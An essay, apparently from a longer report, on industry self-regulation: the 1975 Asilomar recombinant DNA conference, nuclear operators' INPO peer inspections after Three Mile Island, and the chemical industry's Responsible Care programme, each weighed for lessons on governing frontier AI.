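Paul Berg, the Stanford biochemist who led the appeal, had first faced the problem in his own laboratory. In 1971 his group planned to put a cancer-causing monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, worried that the bacteria might spread the virus's DNA to people. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he backed away from the experiment.

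By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had made the technique much easier. When Boyer described it at a conference that June, graduate students asked its two chairs to write to the US National Academy of Sciences about the dangers. The academy asked Berg for help, and he gathered a committee of leading researchers, as Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) recount in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*.

In their open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore and nine others asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines,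 and called for an international meeting. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen.

Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium "was universally observed". Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach came to light. Some Europeans suspected a trick. Charles Weissmann, a biologist in Zürich, remembered someone telling him that the Americans had published the first exciting results and were now setting up a "closed shop", and that they would probably carry on while everyone else stopped.

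### Matching precautions to risk

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. According to *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 155 people took part: 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 journalists. The organisers mostly invited people who were doing or considering the research, or who had expert knowledge of the hazards. A few lawyers came too.

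Berg wanted Europeans to help write the recommendations, and the European Molecular Biology Organization, an association of elite biologists, helped pay their fares. This probably made the recommendations easier to accept for anyone who had suspected that outsiders were being excluded. But the historian Matthew Cobb (2025) notes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that nobody came from China or the Global South. The public was not represented either. Scheffler (2025) reports in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that the Boston chapter of Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent the participants an open letter insisting that the public take part in such decisions.

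By the last evening the scientists could not agree. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium with or without guidelines. Then the lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident. "They put the fear of God into the audience," Berg recalled. The organisers drafted a statement that night, and the next day the participants argued over each section and voted by show of hands.

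The central idea was to match the precautions to the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels:

| Estimated risk | Example | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only |
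| Moderate | Copying unidentified pieces of DNA from mammals, which might contain hidden viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps air from flowing out, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | The more dangerous work with organisms that cause disease | Air locks, showers on leaving, filtered or incinerated exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The weakened bacteria were perhaps the cleverest safeguard, because they would be unlikely to survive if they escaped. The participants thought such organisms could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The biologists needed to build these bacteria, but they also needed to govern themselves with a rule against doing risky experiments without them. They also agreed to keep putting off some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

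None of this was binding. The participants urged scientists to use the statement as a guide until national authorities wrote their own codes. The organisers had a proposal for monitoring compliance in the United States, but the conference never discussed it, and the organisers moved it to an appendix.

The NIH's advisory committee adopted interim rules based on the statement almost at once, and the agency issued full guidelines in June 1976. Most of the committee's members were biomedical researchers, so the rules still came largely from the profession. Each institution needed a biohazard committee to oversee the work. As *Pathogen Security* explains, the guidelines covered institutions that received federal money for this research, which gave them a good reason to comply. The NIH could revise the guidelines as scientists learned more, but individual scientists could not change rules they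 disliked.

### Why biologists complied

The field's small size helped. Michael Imperiale, a biologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the "very tiny number of people" doing the work made it possible to keep it more or less under control. Before the moratorium, some of these scientists kept phoning Berg to ask for materials, and he would find out what they were planning, which was sometimes alarming. Like the fishers of Alanya, these researchers had a fair idea of what others in their field were doing.

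A secret experiment would also have been of little use to an academic biologist, who had to publish it to get credit. Publishing would have revealed the breach, and a journal editor could have refused the paper. The biologist would then have needed another grant, quite possibly from the NIH. In terms of the free-rider model, a cheat stood to gain little and was very likely to be caught.

Scientists also gave up fairly little. The moratorium covered only certain experiments and lasted about seven months before the conference replaced most of it with rules. Baltimore, one of the people asking for restraint, set aside his own polio studies that used the new technique. Nobody was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA, although that was about to change. The appeal might well have failed without a small field and a common funder.

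### Why one refusal spoiled an earlier attempt

Time's *Doomsday* described the moratorium as the first such self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that Germany would use the research to build a bomb. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how Szilard and his friends persuaded leading physicists in the United States and Britain to support secrecy. Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to delay a paper because he thought the majority should decide. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had already published its finding that fission releases neutrons, which might make a chain reaction possible. When the Americans asked Joliot to hold back further results, he refused.

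Joliot believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact and feared losing credit and money to rivals who published first. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, gives a narrower reason, that an American group had sent off a paper before joining the agreement. Publication continued for about another year. One refusal mattered so much because a secret is lost once anyone publishes it, and those who stay silent then give up the credit for nothing. If one biologist had broken the 1974 moratorium, by contrast, everyone else's restraint would still have reduced the number of dangerous experiments. In this respect, publishing the weights of a dangerous AI model is more like publishing the fission results than breaking the moratorium.

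The physicists did better in 1940, after the war had begun. Journal editors started sending papers they were unsure about to a committee of scientists, which advised them whether to publish. The arrangement was still voluntary, but it no longer depended on each laboratory deciding for itself. Two of the findings that stayed out of print were that a reactor could produce plutonium and that enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb.

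### Cambridge and Congress

The biologists had agreed among themselves on how to proceed, but not with the people who lived near their laboratories. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments at the NIH's second-highest containment level. The university's newspaper notice mentioned renovations and research on viruses, but not recombinant DNA. When Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan, he called public hearings and asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country. One protester held a sign reading "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*.

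The city council declared a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories and heard more than 100 hours of testimony. In January 1977 it reported that such decisions did not belong in "the inner circles of the scientific establishment", but it recommended allowing the research with somewhat stricter precautions than the NIH's. The council then wrote the NIH guidelines into city law and prohibited experiments that needed the highest level of containment.

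Scientists complained. Baltimore, who worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that he wanted to do research the NIH allowed but Cambridge forbade. Still, the board's work is good evidence that people without scientific training can learn enough to make a sensible decision about a technical risk, and that public involvement need not end in panic.

The local law also mattered because the NIH had power only over scientists who took its grants, which private companies didn't need. Scheffler estimates that commercial work soon accounted for at least 95% of the use of recombinant DNA. Some Californian companies moved to towns with looser rules. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, instead chose Cambridge in 1980 and helped the city revise its law. It wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive observed that the dispute was settled in Cambridge, while nearby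 towns were still unpredictable. Biogen accepted inspections, though it resisted having to renew its permit every year. Strict rules can therefore suit a company if they are stable.

Congress considered going further. One proposal in 1977 would have punished violations of the NIH guidelines with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment, and Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission with a majority of non-scientists. By 1978 members had introduced 16 bills. Berg, who had started the debate, lobbied against controls on the content and methods of research. Kennedy dropped his bill, and none of the proposals became law.

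The feared disasters did not happen. In 1978 Berg counted more than 250 studies that had produced no sign of harm to people or the environment. The NIH relaxed its guidelines that year and again in January 1980, when it put nearly all experiments at the lowest level of concern. The Asilomar participants had always described their risk ratings as provisional. Watson thought the whole thing had been "hopelessly overblown". He may have been right about the danger, but nobody could have known that in 1974. A clean record under strict containment doesn't prove that containment was unnecessary. The record also stayed clean as the rules loosened, which was more reassuring.

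### Restraint or self-protection?

Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, told attendees that people remember the 1975 conference as a model of responsible self-governance, a needless disruption of science, or a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape oversight (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). Watson held the second view. It is harder to choose between the first and third, partly because they share much of the same account of what happened.

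Both sides accept, for example, that the scientists headed off legislation. *Pathogen Security* presents this as an achievement: "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation." *Trust in Science* quotes Berg, who later wrote that researchers had feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". Some of the lawyers at Asilomar had encouraged this fear, warning that less sympathetic people would step in if the scientists weren't careful. But the restraint was real even if the motive was selfish. The scientists stopped work before anyone had shown that it was harmful, which is unusual in any field. Looking back, Baltimore still thought that things would have been "a lot worse" otherwise.

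The more serious criticism concerns the conference's agenda. There was a session on ethical and legal questions, but the recommendations dealt with keeping organisms inside laboratories. The conference left out deliberate misuse and the genetic engineering of people. The historian Charles Weiner, whom GMWatch (2025) quotes, said that the focus was "on the means, not the ends". Berg thought the meeting succeeded because of this narrow focus, since experts could do something about laboratory accidents. That is a fair defence of the agenda for a four-day meeting, but it does not justify treating the result as a complete answer. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers, had objected at the time that "this group is not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments."

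Two of the omissions look worse in hindsight. According to Cobb, members of the Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. Shortly before the conference, Berg was also horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly sought a patent on a key part of the technique. Cobb argues that if this had come out, the exercise would have looked like a way to get rich. Berg's dismay suggests that it wasn't one, but people who trust a group to regulate itself need to know who stands to profit.

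Other critics think the harm came later. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that self-regulation protected scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually bred distrust. In an editorial summarised in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South* (2025), Shobita Parthasarathy says the conference strengthened the ideas that only experts should guide regulation and that physical dangers mattered most. Western scientists were then unprepared when countries in the Global South raised other objections to genetically modified crops, including over who owned them. It is hard to know how much of this distrust to blame on one conference. Even so, civil society groups marked its anniversary in 2025 by declaring that scientists must not be allowed to regulate themselves (GMWatch, *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference*, 2025).

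### Asilomar for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Asilomar, along with economists, lawyers and philosophers. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the institute collected proposals before the meeting, revised them in small groups and kept only the 23 that at least 90% of the participants supported.

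The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) include a promising principle on competition, that teams "should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another calls for efforts to reduce risks "commensurate with their expected impact". The 1975 statement was based on the same idea, but the biologists also specified what each level of risk required, down to the gloves. The AI principles have no risk levels, no list of experiments to put off, no one assigned to check compliance, and no stated consequences for a company that cut corners.

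In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) make a similar complaint about vagueness. In one principle, for instance, the drafters called for a "constructive and healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers without explaining what would make it healthy. In the drafters' defence, the systems that worried them most did not exist yet, whereas the biologists were regulating experiments that people were already planning. A vague principle is also more likely to win 90% support. Companies have since tried to add specific levels of risk in their safety frameworks, but each company writes its own framework.

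The biologists also wrote their rules during a pause, whereas the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause six years after publishing its principles, by which time companies had much more to lose by stopping.

About 300 people attended the 2025 anniversary meeting, which did not produce new rules for biology either. They published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed the support of only a tenth of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the scientists of 1975 made a promise about their own conduct, which the NIH could turn into a rule, while an entreaty is a request for someone else to act and gives a regulator nothing to adopt. That is a little too strict, since a regulator can also act on a well-argued request, and Cobb regards the more detailed entreaties as a starting point for regulation. But making a request demands much less of people than making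 a promise. Most of the AI principles have the same weakness, because they describe what ought to happen without anyone in particular agreeing to do it.

Imperiale doubts that the original Asilomar could happen again even in biology, because the tools are now cheap and widespread. Blue and Hogan report that participants at a reunion in 2000 had already concluded that the model no longer worked, partly because commercial interests had become so powerful. Frontier AI still has few developers, but they raise most of their money from investors and customers, so no public funder can do for AI what the NIH did for recombinant DNA. In February 2026, Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argued that people should not have to depend on a company's own rules for their safety and basic rights, and called on lawmakers to put red lines for AI into law.

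## Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Other American utilities with nuclear plants saw that the public and the government might turn against all of them. By the end of the year they had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit through which they inspect one another's plants. INPO has lasted more than 45 years, and several writers have looked to it for lessons about AI companies.

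### Hostages of each other

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to describe how the industry changed after Three Mile Island. Before the accident, safety practices were appalling and each utility behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the utilities understood that a company could run its own reactors well and still lose them because another company had run its reactors badly.

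Companies that share a reputation have a reason to prevent accidents, but also to keep each other's failures quiet. After the Three Mile Island accident, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damning information about both companies began to come out. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* recounts that the two sides abruptly settled under pressure from other nuclear utilities, which wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

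Sharing the cost of accidents had not been enough to make the utilities watch each other. Since 1975, federal law had required every operator to help pay for a major accident at any plant, but the money was due only after the accident. In the free-rider model, the cost of a disaster to each company (*D*) was already high, but the utilities acted only once they had seen a disaster.

The presidential commission that investigated Three Mile Island called for strict government standards and said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence". The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened two months later.

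### Inspections, grades and premiums

The board of INPO (the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations) consists mainly of chief executives from the utilities INPO oversees, and each utility pays according to how many reactors it owns. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to INPO, every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously, and there are now 22 members. They help write INPO's standards, which are meant to be higher than the legal minimum.

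The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) studied INPO because it wanted oil companies to set up something similar. At the time, INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where they checked equipment and watched how people worked. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists. It matched the industry's salaries so it could hire people who knew as much as those they were inspecting.

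INPO then gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades.

| Grade | Share of sites, around 2011 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 40% | Congratulations at a dinner in front of the whole conference |
| 2 | 40–50% | No mention at the dinner |
| 3 or 4 | 10–15% | The chief executive usually told the others how the plant would improve, and with a 4 had to explain the grade on the spot |
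| 5 | None since the late 1980s | The plant shut down |

One chief executive told the commission that this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other companies had a practical reason to help the struggling one, and sometimes lent it their experts.

A bad grade also costs money. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. It covers damage to the plant, cleanup of radioactive contamination on site, and losses from interrupted power. NEIL's staff could read the grades at INPO's office, though not take copies, and NEIL charged the best plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show NEIL that it had equally good oversight elsewhere. None had ever tried, and the commission thought NEIL's board would quickly have discussed cancelling the insurance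 of any that did.

Between inspections, INPO monitors plants through the data they send in. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, says in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*) that all plants have reported the same data for about three years, so each can compare itself with the rest. INPO also circulates reports on equipment failures and human errors so that other plants can avoid them.

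Training is the part of INPO's work most closely tied to the law. The NRC requires proper training programmes and lets an accrediting board within INPO's system judge them, but it checks the process every year. Five board members decide each case, and three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. Accreditation is therefore close to supervised self-regulation, while the rest of INPO's work is industry self-regulation.

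INPO thus raised the expected penalty in the free-rider model by making careless operators more likely to be caught and giving them more to lose. A plant that runs steadily is also usually safer and more profitable, so INPO could often ask utilities to do things that were already in their own interest. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites Place as saying that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

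### Peach Bottom

INPO had little authority at first. It earned some through a long dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The dispute appears in Rees's book, and the oil spill commission retells it.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began to report serious safety problems throughout the plant. Some employees were sleeping on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, which scheduled more inspections, met with company officials and sent letters explaining its concerns in more detail. Those concerns eventually prompted the NRC to order the plant shut down.

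Philadelphia Electric then sent the NRC a plan for restarting the plant. An industry panel convened by INPO reviewed the plan and called it seriously flawed. INPO criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes INPO as orchestrating the removal of the chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC.

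Peach Bottom became a symbol of INPO's power within the industry, but it is equally good evidence of INPO's limits. More than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals. Inspections, letters and peer disapproval did not fix the plant, and the company's leaders left only after the government closed it. But the NRC did act on INPO's findings, and a panel of experienced operators was well placed to see that the recovery plan was weak.

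### The regulator behind INPO

INPO can embarrass a utility and raise its insurance costs, but only the NRC can take away its licence. The NRC checks that a plant obeys the law, while INPO pushes it to do better than the law requires and looks at matters the NRC usually leaves alone, such as how well the parent company is run. They meet regularly, and INPO tells the NRC when it finds serious problems at a particular plant, so a utility that ignores INPO can expect to hear from the NRC. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites an argument by Rees and the legal scholar Neil Gunningham that the industry's self-regulation lasts only because the threat of tougher regulation never goes away.

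Electric utilities did much worse with a hazard for which they had no such regulator. Coal-fired power stations produce toxic ash. After political opposition blocked federal and state rules, the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back and the utilities relied on a voluntary plan drawn up by an industry group. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash in Tennessee collapsed and released more than a billion gallons. The oil spill commission cites this as a warning that self-policing should supplement government regulation, not replace it. Coal ash had no equivalent of INPO either, so the case can't show that the missing regulator alone explains the worse result. But it suggests that electric utilities are not unusually good at governing themselves when left alone.

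### Did INPO make the plants safer?

American nuclear plants have improved greatly since the 1980s, when their performance was "dismal", according to the trade publication POWER Magazine, which calls their record today "sterling". Automatic emergency shutdowns had fallen sharply by 2011. INPO reports that at the end of 2024 the typical plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and workers' radiation doses and accident rates were near record lows. There are still occasional setbacks, such as a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record years, which INPO and the utilities took steps to reverse.

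It is much harder to say how much of this is due to INPO. The NRC regulated the same plants throughout, and the people running them gained decades of experience. Utilities also had their own financial reasons to keep reactors running. Every licensed operator joined INPO, so its members can't be compared with similar companies that stayed out.

*The impact of INPO on plant performance and operations* (Khan, 1998), a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to isolate INPO's effect. Khan built a computer simulation of how information moves between INPO and the utilities, then connected it to an existing model of a nuclear utility. Camacho reports that in the simulation INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, even when its purpose was safety rather than efficiency. This is a plausible account of how INPO helps, since a plant that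 hears about a faulty valve elsewhere can replace its own before it fails. But the results depend on Khan's assumptions about how much utilities learn from INPO, so they cannot establish how much utilities actually learned.

The people best placed to judge INPO tend to think highly of it. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chair, told Camacho that INPO's assessments are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and that they make today's safety levels possible. INPO probably deserves a good share of the credit for that safety, though nobody can say how much.

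### Secret grades

People who live near a nuclear plant cannot find out its INPO grade. When the commission wrote, INPO showed the grades only to chief executives and site managers, and to NEIL during its visits. It removed a plant's name before sharing lessons from it with the industry.

INPO's defence is that inspections depend on people speaking frankly. An engineer may admit to a visiting engineer that a maintenance team is cutting corners, but is less likely to if the remark might end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. This argument has some merit. The peers at Peach Bottom were useful because they learned what was really happening inside the plant.

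Secrecy also makes INPO's claims hard to check. INPO aims to halve the number of "consequential events", which are warnings of something worse. In a text dated January 2025, it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place told Gallier that the industry had beaten its annual targets every year. Both statements could be true, but outsiders can't tell without INPO's data. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO and the NRC did not inspect some plants sceptically enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

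INPO's secrecy is tolerable mainly because the NRC inspects the same plants and publishes its reports. If AI companies set up confidential peer review today, the public would have no equivalent government inspection reports to read.

### The startups that have not joined

For most of its history, INPO dealt with established utilities running large, conventional reactors. Now dozens of companies, many founded by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, want to build smaller or more unusual ones. Nine took part in a Department of Energy pilot programme to get new reactors running quickly. In April 2026, Camacho found that only one of the nine, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

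The startup Aalo Atomics said it was "too early" to commit to INPO membership before it knew how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors, and that adapting INPO's model to such reactors raised difficult questions. It promised to use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, thought newcomers that had not seen the benefits of membership tended to regard INPO as more red tape. Place told Gallier that developers also want to protect their intellectual property, so INPO has been drawing up nondisclosure agreements with some of them.

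INPO's answer, as Place argued, is that a serious accident at a startup will hurt every nuclear company, whether or not the startup has joined INPO. He also pointed out that much of what INPO knows applies to any reactor, because people make mistakes at all of them and the equipment outside the reactor is often similar. INPO has created a committee that lets newcomers influence how it adapts. By April, INPO had 11 reactor vendors in its supplier programme and nondisclosure agreements with seven more companies.

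Some of the startups are open to working with INPO. Oklo, whose backers include OpenAI's Sam Altman, hoped to join in 2026, and three others said they might join one of its programmes. Newcomers may also face more pressure later, because insurers use INPO's standards and many applicants for an ordinary NRC licence will have to meet the training rule.

But some of the reactors are already running. Patel's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026) reported that Aalo's test reactor was the fourth in the pilot to sustain a chain reaction by the government's target date of July 4. Oklo's reactor in Texas followed, the first on private land, according to Patel's *Oklo's Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* (2026). POWER Magazine's *A Syzygy in Nuclear Energy* (2026) still counted five designs in November. These test reactors put far fewer people at risk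 than a large power station, but an accident at one could still damage the reputation of the others.

The government's role is changing too. The Department of Energy, not the NRC, authorised the pilot reactors, and Place admitted in January that INPO had not yet decided what to do about them. In October the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies use data from such demonstrations in commercial licence applications (Patel, 2026, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*). The NRC also plans fewer inspections at existing plants, which Nieh has justified by citing the industry's strong safety culture. That argument is risky because the culture developed under a regulator that the utilities had reason to fear.

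### How much of this would work for AI?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw eight lessons for AI, four from nuclear power and four from aviation. They argue that voluntary initiatives can use companies' expertise and resources to reduce risks from frontier AI without overburdening the companies. They make recommendations to both regulators and industry groups.

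INPO's example strongly supports the point about expertise but is less reassuring about the burden on members. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million, nearly $1 million for each reactor. Utilities also lent it skilled staff, opened their plants to rivals' engineers and risked their executives' jobs. An AI body that asked much less of its members might be much less effective.

Shared reputation is the part of the nuclear story that carries over best to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the hacking incidents of summer 2026, but the White House accord that followed covered other developers too. Still, AI companies' reputations are probably less closely tied than those of nuclear operators. A customer who stops trusting one AI model can switch to another, while a household that disliked its utility's reactor could rarely buy electricity from someone else. A scandal at one developer can therefore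 help its rivals, unless it frightens people away from AI altogether.

Competition also makes it harder to share information. The utilities that founded INPO were mostly local monopolies, so a plant in Georgia lost no customers by telling one in Illinois how to maintain a pump. Many nuclear plants have since had to sell their power in competitive markets, and their owners stayed in INPO, so monopoly is not essential. But electricity is the same whoever makes it, while AI companies compete on how good their models are, and an inspector who examines how a company trains its models would see what its rivals would like to know. The reactor startups are closer to AI companies in this respect than the utilities are, so their slowness to join INPO is discouraging.

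Nuclear technology also changed slowly enough for people to learn how to run it. INPO could inspect a reactor, return two years later and find much the same machine. An AI inspector returning after two years would find different models with different abilities, and the company might have replaced its methods as well. Inspecting more often or embedding evaluators in the company would shorten the gap, but inspectors and evaluators would still have less past experience to guide them than INPO's inspectors had.

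AI developers also lack agreed measures of safety. Everyone in the nuclear industry can count emergency shutdowns and radiation doses, and a chief executive with a bad grade can't easily dispute those counts. AI companies have many safety tests but no set of numbers that they all report and accept, so a private meeting of their chief executives could turn into an argument about whose test was fair.

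The largest difference is that the United States has no agency that licenses frontier AI models and could close a developer down. An AI version of INPO that found problems like those at Peach Bottom could complain only to the company and the other members. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' association, has "a very long way to go" before it resembles INPO. Even a much stronger forum would lack the threat of closure that finally worked at Peach Bottom.

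*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look for lessons about AI in nuclear history, much of it about weapons. Critics of the comparison object that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, changes faster and is harder to detect. Hatz replies that the differences can be informative, since it is useful to learn why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It makes sense to use INPO in this way. Its history suggests that AI companies would need common measures of safety and a regulator that could act on them, and governments could help to provide both.

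Some writers on insurance want to start with an AI version of NEIL. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, whose author works for a company that insures AI, points out that an ordinary commercial insurer already covered nuclear operators' liability before Three Mile Island and did not prevent the accident. A mutual might do better because its members pay for each other's carelessness and can vote on who runs it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a dedicated mutual for frontier developers could help cover catastrophes.

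This is promising, but an AI mutual would have a harder job than NEIL. NEIL insures against losses like a ruined reactor, which are huge for the owner. If someone used an AI model to make a biological weapon, the developer's computers would be undamaged and nearly all the harm would fall on other people. Developers would therefore have much less reason to insure against it unless the law made them pay the victims. Premiums would also be hard to set. Trout and colleagues note that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so past losses are of little use for predicting future ones. They propose using tests of the systems' performance to help set premiums.

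Developers are also unlikely to form a mutual on their own. The utilities created theirs only after Three Mile Island, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that overconfident founders tend to buy too little insurance. It therefore recommends that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, and design the requirement so that developers have good reason to insure each other.

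## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Like American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, chemical companies feared that the public would blame all of them, and the largest ones backed a programme called Responsible Care. Chemical companies mostly checked themselves, whereas nuclear operators sent inspectors into each other's plants. Most American chemical companies did not join the programme, so economists could compare members with non-members, which they could not do for nuclear plants.

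### A promise without penalties

The idea for Responsible Care came from Canada. According to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's *Responsible Care* (2004), Dow Canada measured in the early 1980s how people's opinion of the company changed with distance from its plants. People within six kilometres had views about Dow itself. Those further away judged Dow by the reputation of the whole industry, so running a clean plant did little for the company's image.

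The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. Several members balked at signing it, partly because their lawyers feared that after an accident a judge might use it to decide whether the company had been careful enough. In 1984, after the Bhopal disaster and a poll that showed wide distrust of the industry, the association made signing a condition of membership. It then wrote detailed codes, and a panel of outside experts and environmental and labour advocates reviewed draft after draft.

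The American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in the late 1980s. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered community relations, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, and customers' use of the products.

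The codes listed practices for companies to follow but didn't specify the results they had to achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. According to Nash's *Industry Codes of Practice*, there was no deadline at first, and only a consultant who added up the scores knew how each company was doing. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had not expelled anyone, and one board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could go in punishing each other.

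The association tightened its oversight in the 1990s. From 1996 it gave the names of lagging companies to a board committee, which urged them to do more, and some of the companies reportedly resigned. Companies could also volunteer for a review by a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. The reviewers checked, for instance, whether a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan would work.

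Responsible Care required companies to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, tested this by telephoning 192 member facilities and asking nine questions about their policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded, and that only 17% of those answered all nine. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to provide the information.

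### How a shared label can go wrong

Economists worry about two problems with a programme like this. The first is adverse selection, in which poor performers are especially keen to join because they have the most to gain from a good name they haven't earned. For example, a heavily polluting company might join to placate its neighbours. The second is moral hazard, in which companies relax after joining because the label protects them from criticism. A fairly clean company might join and then cancel its plans for a new filter.

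Both problems depend on outsiders being unable to tell members apart. King and Lenox call this a smoke screen. Without a common programme, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something about each company from its response. Membership can also work like insurance, since a company that has an accident can point out that it was following accepted practice.

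In the free-rider model, careless companies that carry the same label as careful ones also get *b*, the benefit of attracting recruits and customers, so *b* no longer gives any company a reason to be careful.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does far more harm than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they expected from a facility of its size in the same part of the industry.

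Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began. They were also larger, better known and more concentrated in the dirtier parts of the industry. Membership did not appear to help them catch up. After 1990, non-members' average yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by about 2.
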